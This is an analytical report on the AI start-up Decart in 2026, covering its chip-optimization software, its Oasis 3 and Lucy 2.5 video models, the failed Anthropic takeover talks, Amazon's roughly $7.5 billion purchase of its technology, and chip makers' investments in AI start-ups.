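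One objection is that others may soon provide most of this for free. Chip makers supply compilers and kernels with their hardware and keep improving them, as Leitersdorf expected in 2024. Nvidia said its software had cut the cost of running the model DeepSeek V4 up to fivefold in one month. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang also offer some portability already, and ran on both Nvidia and AMD chips in SemiAnalysis' tests.

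AI-written kernels could make matters worse for Decart. Writing kernels suits AI agents because a program can automatically check whether a new version gives the right answer and runs faster. In one demonstration, Kimi K2.6 spent 12 hours rewriting the software that ran a small model on a Mac, and raised the small model's speed from about 15 to 193 tokens per second. Tuning a large model across many data-center chips is much harder, but if agents become good at it, a chip maker's customers could do the tuning themselves instead of paying specialists.

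The business could survive for a while because new chips and models keep arriving, and each combination needs fresh tuning. Chip makers also have little incentive to help customers leave. One deal suggests portability had a high market value in mid-2026. Modular, a start-up whose software runs models on several kinds of chip, raised money at a $1.6 billion valuation in September 2025. Nine months later, the chip maker Qualcomm agreed to buy it for $4 billion, according to Contrary Research. That was about the same as Decart's reported valuation in May, although Modular made no video models.

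### Who paid for DOS

Decart reported "significant revenue" from DOS licences but did not name the licensees. Amazon bought access to Decart's models through its API, but that does not establish that it also licensed DOS.

Contrary Research reports that the licences run for one or more years, so some of the revenue should recur. There is no public figure for it in 2026.

On its product page, Decart markets DOS to model developers, companies that run models for others, large businesses, and chip makers. Chip makers could use DOS to make their hardware perform better in benchmarks, but they also have the strongest reason to develop such software themselves.

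Cogito gave Decart a second way to earn money from DOS, by selling tokens instead of software. At the GLM-5.3 price, Decart would have to sell 2.5 trillion output tokens to bring in as much as one $5 million licence, not counting what it charges for input. It would also have to pay for the chips, which a licence customer already has. Contrary Research pointed out that DOS doesn't have to be the best software of its kind to be worth buying, as long as it lowers what the customer already pays per token.

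## June to November 2026: the new versions of Oasis and Lucy

The revenue that Decart mentioned in May came from DOS licences, but its case to investors also relied on two video models. It released new versions of both within two months. Oasis 3 generates driving scenes in which developers can train and test self-driving cars, while Lucy 2.5 edits live video of real people and places. The technical figures below are Decart's own:

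| | Oasis 3 | Lucy 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 10 June 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| Input | Text prompt and driving commands | Live video, text prompts and reference images |
| Output | Three camera views, 512 by 768 pixels each | One 1080p video |
| Frames per second | 22 | 30 |
| Delay | Under 200 milliseconds | Under 40 milliseconds |

### Oasis 3: driving scenes on demand

A developer first describes a place in words, such as a snowy night street with the Eiffel Tower in the background. The driving software then sends steering and movement commands, and the model returns what three cameras on the car would record. Decart's *Introducing Oasis 3* explains that the model makes each frame from the earlier frames and the latest command, much as the first Oasis used a player's key presses. The model also has to keep the three views consistent, so a truck that leaves the left-hand picture should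 enter the middle one at the right moment and size.

Recorded video can test whether the software recognizes a pedestrian, but it can't respond to the software's commands. If the software brakes, the car in the recording keeps moving. In a closed-loop simulation, the scene changes with each action, so the software can learn from the consequences.

Developers want simulation mainly for events too rare or dangerous to record on the road. Decart's examples include a child chasing a ball into a snowy street and a truck running a red light at dusk. If a car encountered the first event once every 10 million kilometers, a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometers a year, would encounter it about once a year. One live simulation could run through a thousand 30-second versions of it in a little over eight hours.

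Developers already use simulators such as CARLA and Isaac Sim, in which people build the scenes and program the physics. Decart says each environment takes hundreds of hours of expert work and still looks more like a video game than a real road. Oasis 3 generates a new environment from a one-sentence description.

Running Oasis 3 at scale could still be expensive. Decart wrote that simulated worlds must be cheap enough to run for millions of hours. If Oasis 3 cost the one cent per second that Decart lists for live video, a million hours would cost $36 million.

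Decart launched its flagship world model on Nvidia B200 chips in CoreWeave's cloud, despite its partnership with Amazon. It trained the model on an open Nvidia dataset for physical AI (AI for robots and vehicles), according to *How Decart built Oasis 3*, a customer story from Weights & Biases, whose software Decart used to track its experiments.

### What a driving simulator has to get right

According to Weights & Biases, picture quality, physical plausibility, response to commands and consistency between cameras can each improve or get worse independently during training. A convincing video is therefore weak evidence that a model meets the other three requirements.

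If each view is 768 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a pedestrian 100 meters away is only about 11 pixels tall. Software that has to spot people at that distance would need sharper images.

Errors in simulated physics are more dangerous in training than in a demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the driving software tries different actions and a separate program rewards the good ones. If the simulated car can pass through a parked van without penalty, driving through the van may be the fastest route, and the software will learn to do it.

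A conventional simulator records the position of every object, so it can detect a crash by checking whether two objects overlap. Decart's product page, *Oasis 3*, describes the model as "not a physics engine", and the output Decart lists consists of camera views. A developer's reward program would have to work out from the pictures whether the car had hit something. Decart supplies sample code for a reward program that developers can change.

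Delays also distort the results. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels 2.8 meters in 200 milliseconds. If the simulated brakes respond 200 milliseconds late, the car may hit the child even though the software would have stopped it in time on a real road. If the simulated clock waits for each frame, a computing delay only slows training.

For testing, the most useful evidence would come from running the same driving software in matching real and simulated scenes. A high score means little if the software fails in the simulator where it would succeed on the road, or the reverse. Decart's launch post includes no such comparison.

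### The faults found in testing

Contrary Research reports problems with Oasis 3 in all of these areas except picture quality and camera consistency, which it does not assess. The surroundings became less consistent over extended use, and a New York street the tester had requested gradually turned into a generic Western city. Controls lagged, and cars passed through objects.

Contrary does not name the tester or give the number and length of the runs, so its account does not show how often the faults occurred. The test may have been TechCrunch's, because the headline of its launch-day report included the words "with some caveats". Decart links to that report on its home page, *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, but does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings. The same page describes Oasis environments as "physically accurate", which is hard to reconcile with cars passing through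 objects.

Decart also said that Oasis 3 corrects drift as it runs. This could be true of blur and color errors even if the content changes, so that a street stays sharp but no longer looks like New York. The likely cause of such a change is the same short memory as in the first Oasis. Once the car has passed the recognizable buildings, the recent frames contain little that is specific to the city.

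Decart was working on this problem, and in October it described a method that stores a whole journey in compact form and reads only the few entries needed for each view, even from almost two hours of video (Decart, 2026). It is unclear whether any version of Oasis uses this method. It could help a street look the same when a car returns to it, but would not by itself make objects solid.

Despite these faults, a ten-second scene with mud on the camera could still help test whether software recognizes a cyclist, since the city has little time to change. Training a car to avoid collisions is much harder to justify, because the car would learn the wrong behavior from incorrect physical responses.

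Large developers may also prefer to build their own simulators. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 for driving and uses it to simulate rare events, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Its engineers can change a scene through text, driving inputs or the road layout, and the model produces data for other sensors as well as cameras. Decart's most likely customers are therefore companies without a comparable model of their own.

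### Lucy 2.5 and self-anchoring

Lucy 2.5 can change clothes and characters, as Lucy 2 did, and can also remove an object or add effects such as fire and water while the video is streaming. Few real videos exist in two versions that differ only by one such edit, so Decart made its own training data. It started with pairs of edited still images and used other models to carry each edit through a whole video.

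An edit must also stay the same as the video continues. Suppose a shopper supplies a studio photograph of a red jacket to try on. At first, the model uses the photograph as its reference. A few seconds into the stream, it saves a frame of its own output, which shows the jacket on the shopper in the room's lighting, and uses that frame as the reference from then on. Decart's launch post, *Lucy 2.5*, introduces this method as self-anchoring.

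The saved frame limits drift because it stays fixed while errors build up in the recent frames. A simplified model shows the effect on one kind of error, such as brightness:

$$e_{n+1}=e_n+d-k(e_n-a)$$

Here $e_n$ is the error in frame $n$, $d$ is the error added with each frame, and $a$ is the error in the saved frame. The number $k$ sets how strongly the model pulls each new frame back towards the saved one.

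If each new frame adds $d=0.1$ levels of unwanted brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, a picture without an anchor ($k=0$) is 180 levels too bright after one minute at 30 frames per second. If the anchor removes 5% of the difference from the saved frame each time ($k=0.05$), the error settles at $a+d/k$, which is two levels more than the error in the saved frame.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on a saved frame, which can be wrong or incomplete. If the frame shows four buttons where the real jacket has five, the model will keep producing four. A frame taken from the front doesn't show the back of the jacket, so the model has to invent it when the shopper turns around. If the shopper walks into another room, the lighting in the frame may no longer fit. Decart did not explain how the model chooses a good frame or when it replaces one.

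The same risk arises whenever a model stores its own output. *Spatial Memory Intelligence* (2026) uses a second model to manage the memory of a generated world, and keeps unreliable material out of that memory so that later frames don't repeat the errors.

Decart trained Lucy 2.5 with the model's own saved frames as references, much as in self forcing. It also kept Lucy 2's technique against drift, called Smart History Augmentation according to The Decoder's *Decart's Lucy 2.0 transforms live video in real time using text prompts*. Decart says edits now last for minutes and survive when a person leaves the picture and returns. It supports this with demonstrations rather than scores, so the improvement over Lucy 2 is hard to measure.

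Self-anchoring would do little for Oasis 3 because a car, unlike a shopper who stays in front of the camera, soon leaves its first street. A saved frame could preserve the general look of New York, but it would not show what is around the next corner.

Decart also had to make the new version fast enough for live use. It stored numbers in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which it said made some operations up to four times faster, and skipped parts of the attention calculation that it considered redundant. It claimed that neither change reduced quality but gave no measurements.

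### Customers, developers and revenue

In its May funding announcement, Decart called Lucy "the only real-time world model running in production at scale" and said that leading enterprises were using it, but did not name any. The best outside evidence came in August, when *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion* (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026) reported that eBay was a customer as well as an investor. The article described virtual try-on as one use of Lucy but did not say which product eBay had bought or for how much.

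In a testimonial on Decart's product page for Lucy, Dmytro Kornilov, the founder of LOOOK.AI, praises the model's use in shops. He does not give the number of shoppers or any effect on sales.

Virtual try-on has to produce enough extra sales to cover its cost. At one cent per second, a 30-second session costs 30 cents. If one session in 50 leads to a sale that would not have happened otherwise, the retailer pays $15 for that sale. This could make sense for an expensive coat but probably not for a T-shirt.

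Streaming has more visible users. Leitersdorf said at a conference in Paris in July that influencers such as CodeMiko were using Decart's technology on Twitch, TikTok and YouTube. Decart also offers streamers a set of tools called Delulu Stream, which, according to Martechvibe, can respond to viewers' prompts and show products during a broadcast. Contrary Research cites one account of streamers who charged viewers $3 per hour for the effects and earned "thousands of dollars per hour" in tips. At $3 each, 12 viewers would cover Decart's listed price of $36 per hour. The account covers only a few streamers and does not include Decart's earnings.

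The evidence of use in advertising is weaker. Leitersdorf said advertising companies were using the technology but did not name them, and Decart's examples of personalized live advertisements describe what customers could do.

Contrary also reports that more than 100,000 developers had built on Decart's models by June 2026, many of them for online shopping and live streaming. It does not explain how they were counted. A developer who tried the free credits once could count the same as a company that streams all day, so the figure shows interest more than regular use.

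None of these sources gives revenue for either model. In August 2025, Calcalist quoted Leitersdorf describing live video as Decart's second source of revenue, but he gave a figure only for the optimization software. A year later, Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* reported that the company's gaming and 3D models had "struggled to generate stable revenue", which led to frequent changes of product. It said most revenue still came from optimization.

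Globes did not name Oasis 3, then only two months old, or Lucy 2.5, then only one month old, so its report mainly reflects how earlier models performed. Its description of frequent changes fits Oasis, which went from a game to a Minecraft add-on to a driving simulator in less than two years. In late November, Huxiu's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026) noted that Decart had still not disclosed how many customers paid for Oasis or how much they spent.

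At one cent per second, only 32 live video streams running day and night would bring in about $10 million a year. If Lucy's revenue was still unsteady in August, customers were either paying for few hours or paying much less than the listed price.

Decart kept developing Lucy for shopping. On 5 November it released Lucy 2.6, which it said showed characters, clothes and products more accurately in live video. Amazon's purchase later that month included neither Lucy nor Oasis, and in early December Decart's company page, *The most efficient AI lab in the world*, was still promoting Lucy 2.6.

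## August to December 2026: the takeover talks and Amazon's agreement

By August 2026, three months after the funding round, at least two much larger companies had discussed buying Decart. The talks became public on 10 August, when Calcalist reported that Decart was negotiating a sale. Calcalist reporters חזני ושולמן (2026) described that report in *העסקה נחתמה* as the start of a saga that ended with Amazon's agreement 15 weeks later.

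### Anthropic and Nvidia

On 13 August, *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was discussing a price of about $6 billion. That was roughly 50% more than Decart's valuation in May, and the deal would have been Anthropic's largest acquisition. Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), and Dina suggested that it wanted to get its computing costs under control before public investors saw its accounts.

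Nvidia held the first serious takeover talks with Decart, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026), which drew on Calcalist's reporting. Press reports also mentioned interest from Amazon, SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, but later accounts of the sale name only Nvidia and Anthropic as earlier potential buyers.

Decart's founders and shareholders turned down a higher offer from Nvidia because they wanted Anthropic shares before the IPO, according to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026). This was a reasonable gamble on the figures then available. Investors had most recently valued Anthropic at around $965 billion, and Globes estimated that the IPO would value it at $2 trillion. If Anthropic had paid with $6 billion of shares priced at the lower valuation, they would have been worth about $12.4 billion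 at the higher one. The real gain might have been much smaller. It is unclear what price Anthropic would have put on the shares, and existing shareholders usually have to wait months after an IPO before they can sell.

On 8 September, Globes relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had withdrawn after due diligence, a buyer's examination of a company's accounts, contracts and technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart* said the examination had lasted weeks. Bloomberg's sources thought Anthropic might still become a customer of Decart or invest in it. Both companies declined to comment.

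The reasons for the withdrawal are uncertain, and i24NEWS wrote as late as 23 November that they had not been publicly established. According to Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026), two of the obstacles were Anthropic's insistence that the founders and top staff move from Tel Aviv to the United States and problems it found during due diligence. Dina's *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart* (2026) also reported, in October, that the founders had refused to move much of the team to San Francisco. *בחרו באנתרופיק* (2026), by the Globes reporter גלעד, includes other guesses from the industry, such as strategic considerations ahead of Anthropic's IPO.

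The explanation matters because a dispute over where people should live would not be evidence about the quality of Decart's technology, whereas problems found in due diligence might be. Amazon's engineers had been using Decart's code on Trainium for over a year, so its later willingness to pay more is some evidence that the software worked. But Anthropic could have found a problem that mattered less to Amazon, such as low revenue or weak sales of the video models.

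Decart went back to Nvidia, which declined to reopen the talks, according to i24NEWS. Nvidia had just bought the AI company Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Globes reported doubts in the market that it would make another purchase at the price Decart's owners wanted. A day after the withdrawal became public, Gilad warned that Decart might struggle to find a new buyer.

### A higher price from Amazon

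On 11 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for about $7 billion. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026), and neither company commented. Globes later reported that the negotiations had lasted two months, which means they began in late September.

Nafea Bshara, the head of Annapurna Labs, led the talks for Amazon, according to Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026). Bshara knew the technology well and, in Decart's funding announcement, had vouched for Lucy 2's use of Trainium. Annapurna also began as an Israeli start-up, so Amazon had less reason than Anthropic to want the team in California. None of the reports on Amazon's agreement mentions a demand that the team move.

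Globes expected Amazon to unveil the deal at its re:Invent conference on 30 November, but the companies signed on the night of 22 November. Amazon announced the agreement the next day without giving a price. Dina reported that a person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that Amazon would pay about $7.5 billion. Calcalist gave the same figure, and Globes put it at "more than $7.5 billion".

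| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported price or valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Funding round led by Radical Ventures | Nearly $4 billion |
| Before Anthropic's talks | Nvidia's offer, which Decart rejected | Higher than Anthropic's |
| 13 August | Reports of talks with Anthropic | About $6 billion, in shares |
| 8 September | Reports of Anthropic's withdrawal | None |
| 11 October | Reports of talks with Amazon | About $7 billion |
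| 23 November | Amazon's announcement | About $7.5 billion |

The price rose after the earlier sale failed, which is surprising because a failed sale usually weakens the seller. The software may have been worth more to Amazon, which designs its own chip and can use Decart's work to improve the chip and attract customers to it. Or the two prices may not be comparable, since Decart's owners expected Anthropic's shares to rise sharply, while Amazon is paying over several years and may not have to pay the full amount.

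### Why Amazon wanted it

Amazon said the technology would help it "further optimize both its inference and custom silicon performance", Deutscher reported. Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's AI models and chips, argued that more efficient computing leads to better training, faster inference and better models for customers at lower cost. "Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip," he said in a statement quoted in KIRO 7's *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026).

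Globes gave a more specific reason, which was that Decart's software lets Amazon's chips process more tokens with the same electricity. A data center can draw only so much power, so getting 20% more work from that power is like having a fifth more data centers. Amazon also plans to use the technology on Inferentia, its older line of chips for running trained models.

To recover $7.5 billion in five years, Amazon would need to gain $1.5 billion a year from the deal, ignoring interest. That is 5% of its annual computing costs if they are $30 billion, or 15% if they are $10 billion. Amazon could also earn some of the money from customers who would otherwise have rented Nvidia's chips. Amazon's own engineers already write compilers and kernels for Trainium, so only what Decart's team adds to their work counts as a gain, and no public test measures that addition.

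Anthropic could be one of the main beneficiaries of the deal, even though it had backed out of buying Decart. It was Trainium's largest customer, so improvements to Amazon's software could speed up its models.

The deal also gives Amazon control of DOS, which Decart had licensed to other companies for several makes of chip. Making it easy to switch away from Nvidia's chips would help Amazon win customers, but Amazon would gain little from software that made it just as easy to leave Trainium. Amazon has not announced whether it will continue to support its rivals' chips.

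Decart agreed to the sale partly to gain scale. In 2024 Leitersdorf had wanted to build a trillion-dollar company rather than sell quickly. Now he said Amazon would give his team "the scale, the customers, and the infrastructure" to pursue its mission faster than it could alone. The founders may also have learned in September how quickly an offer could disappear.

### What the agreement covers

Amazon agreed to buy the proprietary technology behind DOS and to hire the three founders and their researchers and engineers. Bloomberg's source said Amazon was not buying Decart's AI models, and Deutscher wrote that the deal excludes Lucy and Oasis.

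Huxiu instead reported that Amazon bought almost all of Decart's main products except Oasis, which would mean the sale included Lucy. Bloomberg's version has better support because Amazon's announcement, as other outlets describe it, names only the technology behind DOS. Even if the sale leaves out Lucy's parameters, though, it could include some of Decart's fastest kernels, which the company wrote for that model.

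The deal still depended on regulatory approval and other conditions when Amazon announced it, and Amazon gave no completion date, according to 日本時事新聞's *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ 共同創業者3人と研究陣も移籍* (2026). A week later Huxiu described the transaction as complete, but it probably meant that the deal had been signed. US regulators normally have 30 days to decide whether a purchase of this size needs a longer investigation, so approval by early December would have been unusually fast.

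### Buying technology instead of a company

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer purchases a company's shares from its shareholders. It then owns the whole company, including its products, cash, customer contracts, debts and any lawsuits. The employees still work for the same company, which has a new owner.

Amazon used this method in August 2026 when it agreed to buy DuckLabs, a Dutch database company. It said it would acquire the company itself and that the team would join its cloud division when the deal closed.

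In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which assets to buy and pays the company for them. The company keeps everything else, and its shareholders still own the company. They receive money only when the company distributes it, after paying its debts and taxes. Employees don't transfer with the assets, so the buyer has to offer them new jobs.

Some companies license a start-up's technology instead of buying it, and hire the people who made it. GeekWire calls this a "reverse acquihire". In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a start-up mainly to get its staff.

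Amazon had made two deals in 2024 in which it hired a start-up's founders and licensed its technology. In June it hired the founders of Adept, which was valued at more than $1 billion, and paid a fee to use some of its technology. *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept’s cofounders to bolster AI efforts* (Bensinger, 2024) reports that Microsoft had made a similar deal three months earlier, when it hired much of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to pay about $650 million. In August Amazon hired three of the founders of the robotics company Covariant and licensed its models. Amazon said the licence was non-exclusive, so Covariant could still license them to others.

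| Company | What Amazon gets | Who moves to Amazon | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, 2024 | A licence to some of the technology | The chief executive, other founders and some staff | Continued under a new chief executive |
| Covariant, 2024 | A non-exclusive licence to the robotics models | Three of the founders and about a quarter of the staff | Continued to operate on its own |
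| DuckLabs, 2026 | The whole company | The team | Becomes part of Amazon |
| Decart, 2026 | Ownership of the technology behind DOS | Three founders, with researchers and engineers | Unclear |

By buying only part of Decart, Amazon avoids paying for products it doesn't want and would usually avoid old liabilities. If someone brought a claim over the video Decart used to train Oasis, for example, Decart would normally have to deal with it, not Amazon. Amazon also doesn't have to support the shops and streamers that use Lucy, or close down a product with customers.

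A licence also helps the buyer by letting the two sides act almost at once. US law requires companies to notify regulators before completing a large purchase of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers usually falls outside that rule. Regulators can still investigate afterwards, and Microsoft's Inflection deal drew the attention of the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that review mergers.

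Amazon gave up that advantage with Decart. Because it is buying the technology outright, it has to wait for clearance, but it can control who else uses DOS. Under a non-exclusive licence, Decart could have sold the same software to Google or Microsoft. The price also makes more sense for a purchase than for a hiring deal. Decart had about 100 employees, according to i24NEWS, so $7.5 billion is about $75 million per employee.

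### What is left of Decart

The remaining company appears to keep Lucy, Oasis and whatever is left of the money it raised in May. It will lose its three founders and the engineers who built the models. Adept appointed a new chief executive when its founders left, but the coverage of Decart's agreement doesn't name a replacement for Leitersdorf.

It is unclear what will happen to the models and their customers. Decart could hire new engineers, sell the models to another company, or shut them down and distribute its cash to shareholders. Keeping Lucy running requires much less work than developing a new version, but live video costs money for every second someone watches. Whoever runs the models will probably also need Amazon's permission to use the software that makes them fast.

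Amazon does not automatically take over a retailer's contract with Decart to use Lucy. The retailer would not necessarily lose the service, since Decart could keep it running on Amazon's cloud under a separate agreement. But a company planning to build a product on Lucy in December 2026 would want to know who will improve the model and fix its faults.

Companies that license DOS face a different problem, because their contracts run for one or more years and the software they depend on is about to belong to Amazon. Some of them are cloud providers that compete directly with Amazon. They may be reluctant to let its engineers tune their chips, which involves sharing details of their models and hardware. Amazon could honor the contracts until they run out and then stop selling the software, but it has not disclosed its plans for them.

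### How Amazon will pay

Reports disagree about the form of payment:

| Source | Date | Form of payment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globes | 19 November | Cash and stock | Incentives tied to targets over five years |
| i24NEWS, citing Calcalist | 23 November | Cash and stock | Several instalments |
| Globes | 23 November | Shares | Targets over five years |

Globes' second report also describes the payment inconsistently. It says the deal is "structured in shares", but estimates the founders' taxes assuming Amazon pays entirely in cash, and adds that the founders might choose to take part of the payment in shares.

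Payment in a mixture of cash and stock has the most support, since Globes reported it and Calcalist did so four days later. Amazon might, for example, pay investors mostly in cash at the start and give the founders shares over five years. That would explain why sources described the payment differently, but no one has confirmed such an arrangement.

The reports agree that Amazon will spread out the payments. Globes says the founders must stay five years to receive the full amount and will get most of their money in the later years. It calls five years exceptionally long for an acquisition. The condition protects Amazon because much of what it is paying for is the founders' knowledge. New chips and models require new kernels, so the code Decart had written by November 2026 will gradually lose value.

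Delay reduces what an offer is worth. Suppose Amazon paid $7.5 billion in five equal annual instalments, starting a year after the deal closed. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would value those payments at about $5.7 billion today:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{1.5}{1.10^{t}}\approx 5.7$$

Here 1.5 is each year's payment in billions of dollars, and $t$ is the year. On these assumptions, Amazon's offer would be worth slightly less than an immediate payment of $6 billion. Paying more of the money in later years would reduce the offer's value further.

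If Amazon promises a fixed number of shares instead of a fixed sum, the founders would gain or lose with Amazon's share price, and $7.5 billion would only be the value on the day of signing. They would also bear the risk of missing the targets, which neither company has published.

### How much the founders and investors could make

The three founders together own about 64% of Decart, according to Globes. If shareholders divide $7.5 billion in proportion to their holdings, the founders receive $4.8 billion, an average of $1.6 billion each. Globes estimates that founders and employees together hold about 70%. That leaves 6%, or $450 million, for employees, which matches the figure in *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים* (גלעד, 2026). About 100 employees would share the $450 million, an average of $4.5 million each.

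Globes put the top rate of Israeli tax on such gains at 35%, including a surtax. On $4.8 billion, that comes to about $1.7 billion, leaving the founders with $3.1 billion. They would pay the tax on Amazon shares only when they sold them.

The outside investors' 30% would be worth $2.25 billion, about five times the roughly $450 million they had put in. Those who invested early would do far better than those who bought in May. The table applies the stakes estimated earlier for each round to Amazon's price:

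| Round | Amount invested | Estimated share of Decart | Share of $7.5 billion | Multiple of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, October 2024 | $21 million | 17.6% | $1.32 billion | 63 |
| Series A, December 2024 | $32 million | 5.7% | $428 million | 13 |
| Series B, August 2025 | $100 million | 3.0% | $224 million | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | $300 million | 7.5% | $562 million | 1.9 |

These stakes add up to slightly more than the outsiders' 30%, so some of the return figures are probably too high, but the early investors clearly gained more than the later ones. Those who backed Decart when it had little more than optimization software and an unreleased game would make many times their money, while Radical and the other investors in the May round would nearly double theirs. If Nvidia invested about $100 million in May, as Globes reported, its stake would be worth about $187 million.

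Nearly doubling an investment in six months is an excellent result for a venture fund, but the actual multiple could be higher or lower than 1.9. A large part of the $7.5 billion might be retention pay, which Amazon gives people for staying and which investors don't share. If $2.5 billion went to the founders and staff this way, $5 billion would remain for shareholders, and the May investors' 7.5% would come to $375 million. They would still break even if retention pay took $3.5 billion.

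The founders have a conflict of interest because they negotiate both their own pay and the price for everyone's shares. They control most of the company, but investors have board seats and may have rights to block a sale.

Preferred shares could change the division too. Their owners can usually take back their original investment instead of a proportional share of the price, but at $7.5 billion the proportional share is worth more, so that right makes no difference. Owners of "participating" preferred shares get their investment back first and then also take a proportional share of what is left. If the May investors held such shares, they would receive $300 million plus 7.5% of the remaining $7.2 billion, or $840 million in total.

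Some tax may be due earlier than in an ordinary acquisition. In an asset sale, the buyer can pay the company first, and the company may owe tax on its profit before it pays shareholders. Shareholders then owe tax on what they receive. A 20% company tax on the whole price would leave $6 billion to divide among them.

The table shows how each change would affect the result on its own:

| Assumption | May investors receive | Multiple of investment | Founders receive |
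|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split of $7.5 billion | $562 million | 1.9 | $4.8 billion |
| $2.5 billion goes to retention pay | $375 million | 1.25 | $3.2 billion, plus most of the retention pay |
| The company first pays 20% in tax | $450 million | 1.5 | $3.8 billion |
| The May investors hold participating shares | $840 million | 2.8 | $4.6 billion |

Only the first row uses reported figures throughout. The other rows are illustrative because Decart has not disclosed its share terms and Amazon has not disclosed how it will divide the payment.

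Shareholders would also keep whatever Amazon doesn't take. If Decart still had $200 million of the May money, the May investors' share would be $15 million, which hardly affects their return. Selling Lucy or Oasis could add more, but the buyer would get a model without the people who made it.

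## 2026: chip makers as investors and buyers

On 28 September 2026, eight weeks before Amazon announced its agreement with Decart, another chip designer, AMD, agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and World Labs is a start-up that builds world models. Fei-Fei Li, who runs World Labs, created ImageNet, the image database that helped make modern AI possible. Chip companies also invested in several of Decart's other competitors during the year.

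Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised AMD on World Labs' February funding round, lists AMD and Nvidia among the investors. Contrary Research provides the February valuations of World Labs and Runway. *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026) reports the Reactor investment, and *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) covers Emulate. The Odyssey terms are the least certain.

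| Company | Date in 2026 | Deal | Valuation or price | Chip companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | February | Raised $1 billion | About $5 billion | AMD and Nvidia |
| Runway | February | Raised $315 million | $5.3 billion | Nvidia and AMD are shareholders |
| Decart | 18 May | Raised $300 million | Nearly $4 billion | Nvidia |
| Odyssey | Month unclear | Reportedly raised $310 million | $1.45 billion | Amazon and AMD |
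| Emulate | 17 September | In talks to raise up to $700 million | $3 billion to $3.7 billion, pre-money | None named |
| World Labs | 28 September | Agreed sale of the company | $8.2 billion | AMD |
| Reactor | 5 October | Added investors, for a total of $74 million since its founding | Not reported | Nvidia |
| Decart | 23 November | Agreed sale of its optimization technology | About $7.5 billion | Amazon |

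Nvidia and AMD have both invested in Runway and World Labs, so a chip maker's investment did not necessarily tie a start-up to one company's chips.

Reactor, the closest match to Decart's software business, makes software that runs world models faster and more cheaply, and sells a cloud service for running them. Nvidia's venture arm invested in Reactor about a month after Nvidia declined to reopen its takeover talks with Decart. The investment gave Nvidia a small stake in similar technology, although Decart's DOS also covers language models.

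### How a chip maker's investment comes back

A chip maker that invests in one of its customers can earn money from both the shares and the chips. Suppose it pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up. The start-up then spends $60 million on the investor's chips, which cost $18 million to make.

| Step | Chip maker's cash | Reported sales | Reported gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the shares | −$100 million | None | None |
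| Makes and sells the chips | +$42 million | $60 million | $42 million |
| Total | −$58 million | $60 million | $42 million |

The $100 million doesn't reduce the chip maker's reported profit, because the chip maker has exchanged cash for shares, which it records as an asset. After the chip sale, the shares have cost it a net $58 million in cash. If the start-up would not otherwise have bought the chips, the shares could lose up to 42% of their value without leaving the chip maker worse off than if it hadn't invested.

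The start-up may rent its chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. The money then takes longer to return to the chip maker, which gets a sale only when the cloud company buys more chips to meet the demand.

Higher sales can raise the chip maker's share price. The start-up can also use its new computing power to build a better model and raise money at a higher valuation, which makes the chip maker's stake worth more. A $42 million discount on the chips would also have helped the start-up, but it would have lowered the chip maker's reported sales.

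The $60 million overstates new demand if the start-up would have bought some of the chips anyway. If it would have spent $40 million of other investors' money on them, the chip maker's investment added only $20 million in sales.

Whether those sales continue depends on how much the start-up earns from its own customers. A start-up that earns $100 million a year can keep paying $60 million for chips, but one that earns $5 million has to stop when the investment runs out, unless someone else gives it more money.

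### Nvidia's investments

The Next Web reported in May that Nvidia had committed more than $40 billion to AI companies in 2026. It wrote that in most of the smaller deals, Nvidia takes a stake, the start-up signs a long-term commitment for GPUs, and some of the money returns to Nvidia as revenue.

Later figures are larger, but they measure different things. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) gives the total value of Nvidia's equity investments in July. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the cash Nvidia spent on shares up to late October, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025.

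| Amount | What it measures | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $40 billion | Commitments to AI companies since January | May |
| $99 billion | Value of all the shares Nvidia held | 26 July |
| $58.1 billion | Cash spent on other companies' shares in nine months | 25 October |

The $99 billion includes large paper gains. For example, Nvidia paid $5 billion for Intel shares that were worth $30 billion at the end of June.

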